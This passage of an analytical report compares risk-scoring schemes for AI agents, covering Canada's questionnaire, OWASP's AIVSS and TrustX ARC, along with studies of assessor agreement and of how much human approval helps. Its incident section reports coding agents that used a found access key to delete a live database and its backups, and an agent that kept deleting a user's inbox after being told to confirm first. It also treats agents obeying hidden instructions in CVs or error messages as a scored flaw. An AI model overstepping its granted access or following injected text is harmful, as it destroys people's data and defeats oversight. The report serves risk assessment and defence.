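Any particular set of weights is also hard to justify. *AURA* (2025), a framework for scoring agents' actions, can weight every dimension equally or give more weight to those that apply in more contexts. It draws its dimensions from a comparison of 11 governance frameworks, all of which include accountability and nine of which include human oversight or autonomy. This is a reasonable way to avoid important omissions, but the number of frameworks that mention a danger doesn't measure how much damage it does.

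With a table of impact against likelihood, the assessor rates a possible harm on both scales and reads the risk level from the cell where the two ratings meet. Because the table has only two inputs, ten mild ratings can't obscure a severe one. GovTech's framework in Singapore uses two such scales, and the Dayos tiers are similar but use reversibility instead of likelihood.

Many organisations fill in the cells of a risk matrix by multiplying the impact and likelihood ratings, which can be misleading because the ratings are only labels. Suppose each step up in impact means ten times the damage, from $100 at level 1 to $1 million at level 5, and each step up in likelihood means ten times as many incidents, from one in a thousand years at level 1 to ten a year at level 5. A harm with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 then costs $1,000 a year on average, and so does a harm rated 3 for both.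 But the products are 5 and 9, so the rarer harm scores only about half as high. For a small company, the rarer harm may well be worse, because the company could survive a loss of $10,000 but not one of $1 million. A company can avoid this problem by marking every cell with an impact of 5 as high instead of multiplying.

The remaining option is to let the worst factor set the level, as the American FIPS 199 standard does with confidentiality, integrity and availability. The key-destroying agent would then get a 5. This rule never hides a severe factor, but it can put nearly everything in the top level. If an agent has a 10% chance of a top mark on each of twelve factors, and the factors are independent, the chance of at least one top mark is

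1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

Bad marks tend to occur together in real agents, so the true share would be lower. Still, a company that adds factors to be thorough also puts more agents in its top level.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment adds up points to set a risk level. Federal departments must complete it for automated systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. They complete it when they start designing the system and again before they put it into use, and they publish the final results.

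The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk in six areas.

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, and the people the system serves | 10 | 22 |
| System | Its capabilities, who built it and who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
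| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs and whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, finances and the environment, including their duration and reversibility | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification and measures against bias | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation: whom the department consulted, and what it has done about data quality, fair procedures and privacy. If a system gets at least 80% of these points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score. Otherwise, the score stays the same. The resulting percentage determines which of four levels the system is assigned.

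The levels are defined largely by reversibility and duration. The table below combines the current percentage bands with the definitions and some duties from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government has since revised and renumbered the directive, but peer review and human involvement still increase with the level.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Peer review | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
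|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | The system | None |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | The system | None |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

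Suppose an immigration department builds an agent that reads work permit applications, requests missing documents and decides the simple cases. It gets 90 of the 169 risk points, which is 53%, or Level III. If it also gets 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it is just over the 80% threshold, and its score becomes

90 × 0.85 = 76.5 points, or 45%.

The agent is now at Level II. With 61 mitigation points, one fewer than it has, it would have stayed at Level III, and the 2023 duties would have required a person to make the final decision on each permit. Better consultation and privacy work can thus remove that requirement, though neither makes a wrongly refused permit easier to reverse. The same deduction would lower the level of any system with a risk score between roughly 87 and 99 points.

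Reversibility also has less influence on the level than the definitions suggest. The level depends on the total score, and all 20 impact questions together are worth 52 points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is only Level II. No real system would have that profile, but the other questions dilute the impact answers in realistic cases too. An official might rate a decision as irreversible and perpetual, which is how Level IV is defined, and still get Level II.

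The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat previously described the tool's levels as "distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration". The current description reflects the arithmetic more accurately because it says only that the levels "also vary" with these criteria, alongside the system's context and data.

Uncertainty lowers the score too. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the lowest-scoring option, so a poorly understood agent could get a lower risk level than one its developers have studied carefully. Choosing the highest-scoring option would be safer, at least for questions about harm.

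One model that helps manage employment insurance work scored low enough to be placed at Level I, which requires no peer review. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the model show 30 risk points, 29 mitigation points and no deduction, based on an older version of the questionnaire.

### Does the Canadian tool fit agents?

It fits agents that help decide something about a person or a business. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make one decision in a series, produce a summary for an official or recommend an option, even if a person makes the final decision. Many agents do this kind of work in offices. A small pilot is also covered if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, whereas American agencies can exempt pilots from OMB's rules.

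Agent A, which ranks job applicants, would need an assessment if a federal department used it. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the directive to internal services such as hiring, and the scope guide lists résumé screening as an example. The directive would cover the agent even though a recruiter chooses whom to interview.

Agent B would get no score, even if it ran a department's servers instead of a retailer's, because deploying a fix or deleting old data is not normally an administrative decision. The department's security and privacy rules would still apply, but nobody would have to fill in the questionnaire before using the agent, even though its worst accident could destroy every permit application on file.

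The tool also has no area for permissions. Its questions about the system's capabilities may capture some of this, but they share 17 points with questions about who built the system and who is accountable for it. One version of the work permit agent might only draft a decision letter, while another could also send it and change the applicant's status in the border database. Their risk scores might differ by a few points because the underlying decision is the same, but a security team would probably treat them as completely different systems.

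### OWASP's score for flaws in agents

The scoring system from OWASP, an industry community best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, deals much more directly with what an agent can do. OWASP is not a public authority, so nobody has to use its scores unless a customer or employer requires it. Its group for generative AI, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), has more than 30,000 members and takes sponsorship from companies such as F5 and WitnessAI.

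The current version of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) dates from 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026) in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. An assessor uses AIVSS to score a single security flaw in one agent, rather than the agent as a whole. The assessor starts with the flaw's score under CVSS, a widely used system that rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, and AIVSS then raises that score according to how much worse the agent could make the flaw's effects.

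OWASP's example is a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but much worse in an agent that can read the database, identify valuable records and email them to a competitor.

The formula has two steps. The agent's contribution, which OWASP calls the uplift, is

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T,

and the final score is

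AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M.

F is the sum of ten factors about the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown that it can be exploited, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong. A score of 9 or more is critical, 7 or more is high, 4 or more is medium, and anything below 4 is low.

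The table lists the ten factors and applies them to Agents A and B, assuming that the two run on similar models, keep partial logs and retain memory only within a session.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human sign-off | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad tools with a lot of authority | 0 | 1 |
| Language | Turns plain-language prompts directly into plans and tool use | 0.5 | 1 |
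| Context | Makes decisions from a wide range of signals around it | 0 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Varies a lot from run to run, with weak guardrails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | Takes on different roles or crosses between customers' systems | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 0 | 0 |
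| Self-modification | Changes its own tools or control flow, or writes and runs code | 0 | 1 |
| Sum (F) | | 2 | 6.5 |

The list of factors includes autonomy and system access, and the access factor distinguishes read-only tools from those that can write. It doesn't include reversibility, so an agent that deletes files gets the same number of points whether the files go into a recycle bin or are permanently erased.

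One of OWASP's examples is an agent that runs a city's water treatment plant. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds it false readings, and the agent shuts off the water supply and starts a decontamination procedure. The flaw's CVSS score is 6.9, which is medium, partly because the attacker needs a trusted laptop on the local network. The agent's factors add up to 7.5, somebody has shown that the attack works, and there are no useful safeguards:

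uplift = (10 − 6.9) × 0.75 × 0.97 ≈ 2.26

AIVSS = (6.9 + 2.26) × 1 ≈ 9.2.

The flaw is now critical. The most effective response might be to clean the laptop and also restrict the agent, for instance by requiring an operator's approval before it can shut off the water. OWASP gives similar advice when the uplift is much larger than the original score, because the main problem is then how the organisation has deployed the agent.

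Suppose testers find that Agents A and B both obey hidden instructions in text they read, such as a CV or an error message. To isolate the effect of the agents' own properties, assume that the flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0 in both, that T is 0.97, and that neither agent has safeguards.

Agent A: 6 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.97 ≈ 6.8, or medium

Agent B: 6 + 4 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 8.5, or high

In practice, the gap would probably be larger. CVSS counts damage to other systems as well as to the one the attacker enters, so the same trick should get a higher starting score in an agent that controls live servers.

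Because the uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, the final scores for serious flaws cluster near 10. Six of OWASP's examples start between 5.8 and 9.4 and finish between 8.9 and 10. The agent's properties therefore add most to the scores of minor flaws, which is the system's purpose, but security teams get a long list of very high scores and little help in ordering them.

Safeguards lower the score. Strong safeguards multiply the sum of CVSS and the uplift by 0.67. That sum cannot exceed 10, so the final score cannot exceed 6.7, and no flaw can be rated high or critical. With strong safeguards, the flaw in the water treatment agent would score 6.1, below its original CVSS score of 6.9, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor. An assessor should therefore be very reluctant to accept a vendor's claim that its safeguards are strong. OWASP requires evidence that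 safeguards work under realistic conditions and assumes by default that they are weak. This default is a better way to treat missing information than Canada's. OWASP also describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional, to be adjusted once organisations report how well their safeguards perform.

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores or read much into differences within a band, such as 9.4 against 9.7. A score of 8 means more risk than a score of 4, but not twice as much. The formula itself conflicts with this advice, because adding up the ten factors assumes that half a point for patchy logs represents as much risk as half a point for write access. OWASP identifies different factors as the most important for different kinds of attack, but the formula always weights all ten equally. OWASP is also developing a decision-tree method, which would avoid some of these problems because a tree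 can start with the most important factor.

### TrustX ARC

TrustX ARC puts the whole agent in one of three tiers, and Liu and colleagues designed it so that one severe factor can decide the tier. In the Singaporean framework by Khoo and colleagues, which is also abbreviated ARC, developers score each risk separately.

TrustX ARC gives 1 point for a low grade, 2 for medium and 3 for high on each of its twelve dimensions. The table shows what earns a 3, with marks for the two example agents.

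| Dimension | What a 3 means | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Nobody oversees it in real time | 1 | 3 |
| Decision scope | Its decisions affect the whole organisation | 1 | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | It runs in continuous feedback loops | 1 | 3 |
| Action authority | It can carry out full transactions | 1 | 3 |
| System reach | It reaches outside systems or crosses domains | 1 | 2 |
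| Blast radius | It could harm the whole organisation or the public | 2 | 3 |
| Persistence | It has long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Its actions are irreversible or have cascading effects | 1 | 3 |
| Control authority | It directs a fleet of other agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | It uses regulated or crown-jewel data | 3 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | It combines data across sessions or infers new facts | 2 | 1 |
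| Data egress paths | Data can leave through several tools or to the outside | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 17 | 28 |
| Average | | 1.42 | 2.33 |

The assessor also picks one of the Knight Institute's five levels of autonomy, from operator to observer. Liu and colleagues treat Levels 1 and 2 as low risk, Levels 3 and 4 as medium and Level 5 as high. The rules for the final tier are then:

- **Tier 1, low risk:** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
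- **Tier 2, medium risk:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy at Level 3 or 4 also lifts a borderline agent into this tier.
- **Tier 3, high risk:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at autonomy Level 5.

They call this a "critical dimension" approach. Their example is a decision support tool that only gives advice. Its average score of 1.42 is below the 1.5 threshold, but it is placed in Tier 3 because it scores 3 for data sensitivity, since some of these tools use medical or financial records. The agent that destroys encryption keys would also be in Tier 3 because of its reversibility score.

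Liu and colleagues use the average score to separate low from medium risk, but removing it would not change any agent's tier. An agent can't average 1.5 without scoring 2 or more on at least one criterion, and a single 2 already puts it in Tier 2. The average is still useful as a rough sign of whether an agent has one problem or many.

Tier 1 agents need documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 adds safeguards such as an off-switch and limits on the model's behaviour. For Tier 3, Liu and colleagues suggest outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and perhaps board approval. The first three authors work at the Responsible AI Institute, which itself offers outside validation and "third-party trust badges", so it may benefit if many agents reach the top tier.

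Liu and colleagues apply the rubric to typical agents of seven kinds and place four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1, the low-risk tier. A Tier 1 agent must have no memory, even within a session, and use only public or non-sensitive data. A tool that suggests the next line of code to a programmer is in Tier 2 because it remembers the session and can see confidential code. Elsewhere in the framework, however, Liu and colleagues expect the same kind of tool to be in Tier 1.

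They discuss the objection that this is too restrictive and might discourage useful products. They give the example of software that British hospitals introduced despite its high-risk features, and they think it has made clinical work much more efficient. They reply that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards, and that no number of harmless properties should offset a dangerous one.

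The reply is convincing for an agent that can do permanent damage, since good scores on other criteria will not undo that damage. It is a weaker defence of having only three tiers. A hospital with 40 agents in Tier 3 still has to decide which to examine first, and the tier doesn't help it choose. The hospital could rank them by how many 3s each has, but this would bring back the kind of counting the rule was meant to replace.

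The rule also works only if the assessor notices the severe factor. In Liu and colleagues' own example, an agent that makes payments gets a 1 for action authority, although the rubric reserves a 3 for "full transaction execution authority". It also gets a 1 for reversibility, which treats payments as fully reversible. The agent ends up in Tier 2 with an average of 1.25, but it would be in Tier 3 under a stricter reading of the same rubric. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may interpret the dimensions differently, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on the result.

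### Why the two methods disagree about Agents A and B

TrustX ARC puts both agents in Tier 3, while AIVSS rates the same flaw as medium in Agent A and high in Agent B. The disagreement comes almost entirely from Agent A's 3 for data sensitivity, its only mark above 2. Agent A gets that mark because it reads job applications, which contain personal data that privacy laws regulate. AIVSS has no factor for sensitive data, because the CVSS score is supposed to include the harm from a leak.

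An assessor could reasonably call the applications "internal or confidential" and give them a 2. Agent A's average would then fall only slightly, from 1.42 to 1.33, but the agent would drop to Tier 2, and both methods would rank Agent B higher.

Agent A's level of autonomy is also debatable. Liu and colleagues put decision support tools at Level 1 or 2 because a person makes the final decision, and Agent A fits that description. But it also resembles the Knight Institute's example of a Level 5 agent, and a Level 5 rating would put it in Tier 3 whatever its other marks.

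The two methods also differ in what they measure, since AIVSS scores vulnerabilities, while TrustX ARC classifies the agent. Suppose Agent B has no known vulnerability but misjudges which data the shop still needs and deletes the only copy of last year's orders. No attacker was involved, and the agent used a permission its owner had deliberately given it. A security team looking only at vulnerabilities might never have scored this risk, whereas TrustX ARC would have put the agent in Tier 3 before it started work.

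Neither method properly addresses the most obvious danger of Agent A, that it might rank good applicants low for bad reasons. TrustX ARC has a checklist of further risks, including credit decisions and the handling of personal information, but the checklist affects only which safeguards it recommends, not the tier. Agent A therefore reaches the top tier because its data could leak. If a company responded by encrypting the applications, that would not help an applicant whom the agent underrates. Canada's questionnaire includes questions about equality and individual rights, so it would be the best of the three for Agent A, though it would not cover Agent B.

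Making an agent safer can lower its average score without changing its tier. Suppose the retailer starts keeping complete backups for a year, so that it can recover anything Agent B deletes. This removes one of the worst risks. If Agent B's reversibility score falls from 3 to 1, its average falls from 2.33 to 2.17, but it stays in Tier 3 because five other dimensions still score 3 and it works at autonomy Level 5. The retailer would have to lower all of these before the tier changed, and it can't make the shop less public.

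In AIVSS, the backups don't change any of the ten factors, but an assessor might count them as part of the safeguards. If the retailer's safeguards as a whole were strong, the flaw in Agent B would score

8.5 × 0.67 ≈ 5.7.

This score is lower than the 6.8 for the same flaw in an unprotected Agent A. The lower score may be fair if the safeguards prevent most of the damage. Backups alone would not justify it, because they can restore deleted orders but can't stop an attacker from copying customers' addresses or putting a fake payment page on the live shop.

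## Do assessors agree, and do the risk levels predict harm?

Assessors agree fairly well on what an agent's tools can do, but much less on how autonomous the agent is. No published study seems to have examined whether agents rated as higher risk go on to cause more harm.

### The Georgetown experiment

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) describes a large test of whether assessors agree, run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET developed four classification frameworks with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security, then ran two rounds of a survey in late 2020. In the survey, 361 members of the public made 1,831 classifications. They read short descriptions of several systems, such as a warship's missile defence or a program that finds icebergs in satellite images, and picked a level for each dimension of one framework.

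Frameworks A, B and C had two dimensions, autonomy and impact, and differed mainly in how they labelled autonomy. Framework D, an early version of the OECD's, had nine dimensions. Aiken counted a rating as consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level for a system. The table gives the share of consistent ratings.

| Who rated the systems | Impact | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Public, Framework C | 5 of 8 systems | 2 of 8 systems |
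| Public, Framework D | 5 of 7 systems | 1 of 7 systems |
| US officials, Frameworks A to C | 57% of ratings | 29% of ratings |

There were only 11 officials, so their figures mean little by themselves, but they show the same pattern.

Respondents also matched the experts less often on autonomy than on impact. With Framework C, they chose the experts' level for 73% of impact ratings and 48% of autonomy ratings on average. Guessing among the three levels would have matched about 33%. With Framework D, respondents rated autonomy consistently for only one system, a program that predicts drug interactions. Most (76%) rated its autonomy as medium, but the experts had rated it low.

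Better wording improved agreement a little. Framework C replaced "high", "medium" and "low" autonomy with "action", "decision" and "perception", which describe what the system does without a person. A summary table of the levels also helped. But some systems are hard to place under any wording. The iceberg program automatically adds its findings to a safety database, which officials then consult. One assessor could call the entry an action, while another could call it information for a human decision.

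The 65% threshold is also fairly demanding. When Aiken lowered it to a simple majority, the share of consistent autonomy ratings more than doubled for Frameworks B and C and tripled for D. The experts disagreed with each other too, so Aiken trusts the accuracy figures less than the consistency figures.

The experiment predates today's agents. None of its systems could take an open-ended request and choose among dozens of tools, an ability that probably makes autonomy even harder to judge. The experiment also had no dimension for system access and included reversibility under impact, so it does not show how well people agree on either.

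### Newer tests of agreement

Several newer studies measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Assessors agree most when they classify tools. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people labeled 120 tools by what each can do, such as read, delete, send or spend, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.88. Agreement was about as high, on a similar measure, for how sensitive a tool's data is and whether its effects reach beyond the user. However, they saw only the tools' names, descriptions and input formats, so a misleading description could have misled all three.

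Agreement is lower on how closely people should be involved. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked experts how much human involvement various work tasks need, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.51. People may agree even less on single actions. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people used the same instructions to decide at which of an agent's 56 actions someone should step in. They picked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and two of them had no action in common.

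These studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that system access is easier to grade consistently than autonomy. None of them measures agreement on reversibility separately.

Whether assessors agree on a system's EU risk level seems to depend on how clearly the system fits a use listed in the AI Act. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to classify two systems. All five rated a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk. For a medical imaging tool that also predicts body statistics from scans, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. The researchers picked the second tool because its classification was debatable, so this split doesn't show how often assessors typically disagree.

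Missing information was part of the problem. The researchers' software looked for 44 facts that can affect a system's risk level, but one system's documentation contained only six of them and the other's only five. Aiken had also found that classifying technical characteristics takes more information than is usually available.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of a large industrial company classify AI systems under the EU's AI Act with an online questionnaire. In the main round, 21 of 67 had difficulty with particular questions, most often the question of whether another EU law required an outside assessment of the product. In an earlier round, which researchers observed, people struggled most with systems that had many functions or were still changing, a description that fits many agents. The study shows how hard the task is, but because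 the employees assessed different systems, it doesn't show how often two people reach the same answer.

AI models have some of the same difficulties as human assessors. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) had two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, label 177 research abstracts, mostly about agents. The models agreed on the level of autonomy for 68% of the abstracts, compared with at least 79% for features such as the agent's goal or type. Both are older models, and they were given only the abstracts.

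Yan tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 tools it had not seen. It agreed with the human labellers on the main action for 90% of the tools. But when Yan had it classify ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs. In a simulation where a user banned one kind of action, such as deletion, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that should have been blocked.

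Models also identify the EU's high-risk category reasonably well when given a clear scenario. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), the tested system found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. It had more trouble telling the two lowest levels apart. Short written scenarios leave out much of what makes real cases hard, such as contradictory brochures from a vendor.

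### Do higher levels mean more incidents?

Even if assessors agreed perfectly, the risk levels might not predict harm. Researchers could test whether they do by rating several thousand agents, waiting a year and comparing how many incidents occurred at each level.

Existing research mostly starts from incidents. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collects news reports of AI incidents from around the world and gives each incident a risk level. Because these levels are assigned after the harm, they do not show whether anyone would have assigned the same level beforehand. The collection also leaves out agents that never made the news, so it cannot be used to calculate what share of high-risk agents cause harm.

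News reports rarely contain the details needed to judge what an agent could access or whether its actions could be reversed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, while developers know which tools they gave their systems. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the EU's risk levels as the result of an abstract assessment by the legislator and the Commission. The EU did not derive them from incident rates.

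A proper study would need to be large, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 low-risk agents causes a serious incident each year (p₁ = 0.001), compared with three in 1,000 high-risk agents (p₂ = 0.003). To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 7,800

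agents at each level.

If high-risk agents get better backups and closer supervision because of their level, they may cause no more harm than low-risk ones. The levels would then appear useless for predicting harm because they had led to safeguards that prevented it.

Counting near misses would help with both problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that blocks risky actions by Claude Code. At Anthropic, the check stopped the agent from shutting down processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software and from making deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action. Many of those actions were probably harmless, so someone would have to sort them, but researchers could learn much more from them than from a handful of disasters.

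### Would the criteria have flagged known incidents?

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model, deleted the live database of a start-up called PocketOS. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Tom Smith, 2026), a post on a programmers' site, the agent had found an access key in the company's code during a routine task. It used the key to reach the database and deleted the backups as well.

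Another database was lost in July, when Claude Opus 5 treated a live system as a test system. The Russian security site SecurityLab reported that only part of the data could be recovered from backups, and it blamed the developer for giving the agent unlimited permissions.

Yan describes a third case, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the fourth, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work.

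The table shows whether each criterion would probably have warned an assessor beforehand. Some entries are guesses, because the public accounts are short.

| Incident | Autonomy | System access | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Probably | Only if the assessor counted keys the agent could find | Only if the assessor asked who could delete the backups |
| Live database mistaken for a test | Unclear | Yes | Only if the assessor had checked that the backups were complete |
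| Inbox | Not if the assessor trusted the instruction to confirm | Yes | Depends on whether deleted messages could be recovered |
| TV season | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the assessor assumed there was a working backup |

Of the three factors, system access predicts harm best, provided that it includes everything an agent could reach, not just what someone meant to give it. Reversibility would have been easy to misjudge at PocketOS, where an assessor might well have heard that the company kept backups and marked a deletion as reversible. Autonomy would have been similarly easy to misjudge in the inbox case, because a written instruction to ask first does not force an agent to ask.

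None of the four would have counted as high-risk under the EU's list, which doesn't include programming, sorting email or editing television. However, the list was never meant to protect companies' files.

These four cases are weak evidence that access predicts harm. They became known because something went wrong, and a great many agents with similar access have presumably never deleted a database. A rule that rated every agent as high-risk would also have predicted all four incidents. The cases do show that an assessor can use the right criteria and still get the wrong answer by trusting an untested backup or an unenforced instruction.

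### Categories for agents that change

PocketOS's agent became more dangerous partway through a task, when it found the key. Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Toward Adaptive Categories* that fixed categories suit such systems badly. The same model can summarise an article and then help with a medical decision. A system's behaviour can also shift as its data change. When several agents work together, they can each contribute to a decision that no single agent made.

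People's behaviour can also change while the software stays the same. Engin and Hand give the example of a clinical tool that is first used for advice. As doctors come to trust it, they rarely overrule it, so its recommendations in effect become the decisions, but the tool is still officially classified as advisory.

They propose tracking three dimensions continuously:

- **Decision authority:** whether the person or the AI really makes the decision.
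- **Process autonomy:** how far the system works without human intervention.
- **Accountability:** how responsibility is divided among the people and organisations involved.

Thresholds on these dimensions would then define the categories, just as a body mass index above 25 defines "overweight" and one above 30 defines "obese". A hospital could track how often doctors overrule its diagnostic tool, and tighten supervision when that rate falls too low. Another threshold would be the point where people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.

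The clinical example is convincing, and an override rate is easy to measure. But the proposal depends on placing systems accurately on scales such as autonomy, where Aiken found that people disagree most. For a similar reason, Khoo and colleagues doubted that organisations could use such scales. Engin and Hand acknowledge that there are no standard methods for measuring where a system falls on them. Their three dimensions also leave out system access and reversibility, so a hospital could track all three and still not notice that its agent had gained permission to delete records.

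Fixed categories have practical advantages over a score that changes over time. A company can find out which duties apply before it spends money on a product. A regulator can show in court that a system ranks job applicants, but would find it far harder to prove that the system's autonomy score rose from 6.1 to 6.4. Companies could also dispute every measurement, or adjust whatever the regulator measures. Engin and Hand accept much of this. They call categories essential, warn that rules which change too quickly create uncertainty, and suggest keeping tiers like the EU's as a baseline while tracking the dimensions within them.

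Fixed categories can also cope with many changes if somebody must reclassify the agent after specific events. A new tool, permission to write where the agent could only read, a new model and the removal of an approval step are easy to define, and software can record most of them. Reclassifying only after such events would miss doctors who gradually stop overruling a tool, so it makes sense to also check regularly how people use the system.

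Anthropic made such a change in August 2026. Claude Code used to ask for approval of each action by default, but from 14 August, new sessions on several plans started in auto mode, where software reviews the actions instead. Users who had chosen their own default kept it. If a small company had classified the agent in July as "a person approves every action", that classification could have been wrong by September even though the company had changed nothing.

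### How much is human approval worth?

Many methods lower an agent's risk if a person approves its actions. How large this discount should be depends on how many harmful actions the reviewer stops. If that share is c, and the agent would cause harm H without review, then

remaining harm = (1 − c) × H.

GovTech's framework in Singapore effectively sets c to 1 for some capabilities, while the European Commission effectively sets it to 0.

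In Anthropic's largest test, 1,053 paid testers did coding work with Claude Code, and the company replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, so c was about 0.14. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Real users may be more careful than these testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing human approval with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But its usage data also suggest that real users are often not careful. They approve 97% of requests, although most of these are probably safe, and they start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

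Reviewers did better in Yan's study, in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed these seven 40% of the time, so c was about 0.6. Some of the seven were fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of reviewers allowed. Without that call, the rate falls to 32%. But 35% of reviewers let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet without being asked to.

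Fewer approval requests do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Another group in Yan's study first set general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received an average of 11 approval requests instead of 18, but when asked about actions they had not requested, they approved 67% of them. Most had chosen the rule "ask me", which postponed the decision. The group felt no less in control than the others. Yan assigned some of its members separately from the original random draw, and the groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

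Users make some poor decisions because requests often don't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had set the agent to approve everything automatically in 80 of those, and the request was uninformative in 31. For instance, approving the command "python3 setup.py" allows any code in that file to run, but the request doesn't show the code.

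*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore treat a tired user's clicks as permission to ask less often. The study suggests that each approval request should show whether the user could recover from the action. At PocketOS, however, such a label might have wrongly indicated that a backup was available.

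People seem to review more actively when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This does not prove that they spot more dangers in plans, since they may just be stating preferences about how to do the work. Still, it suggests that human review of a few well-explained decisions should lower an agent's risk rating more than review of hundreds of routine ones.

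Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment gives little support for this if the reviewer is typical. The testers rejected only six commands that the automated check would have allowed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. An engineer who knows the system and has time to think would presumably add more.

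An organisation can measure how much protection its own reviewers add. Suppose the owner of Agent B wants to lower the agent's risk level because engineers now approve every deletion. The owner could first add a few fake requests to delete live order records to the engineers' queue and count how many they reject.

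## How would the same agent be classified in different countries?

Agent A, which ranks job applicants, is high-risk under most laws that classify AI by its purpose. Agent B, which runs an online retailer's servers by itself, falls outside nearly all of those laws, but the cybersecurity agencies would consider it far more dangerous. Few of these classifications are certain. Many depend on who uses the agent, and some depend on whether a recruiter opens the applications or only reads the agent's ranking.

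### Agent A, the applicant ranker

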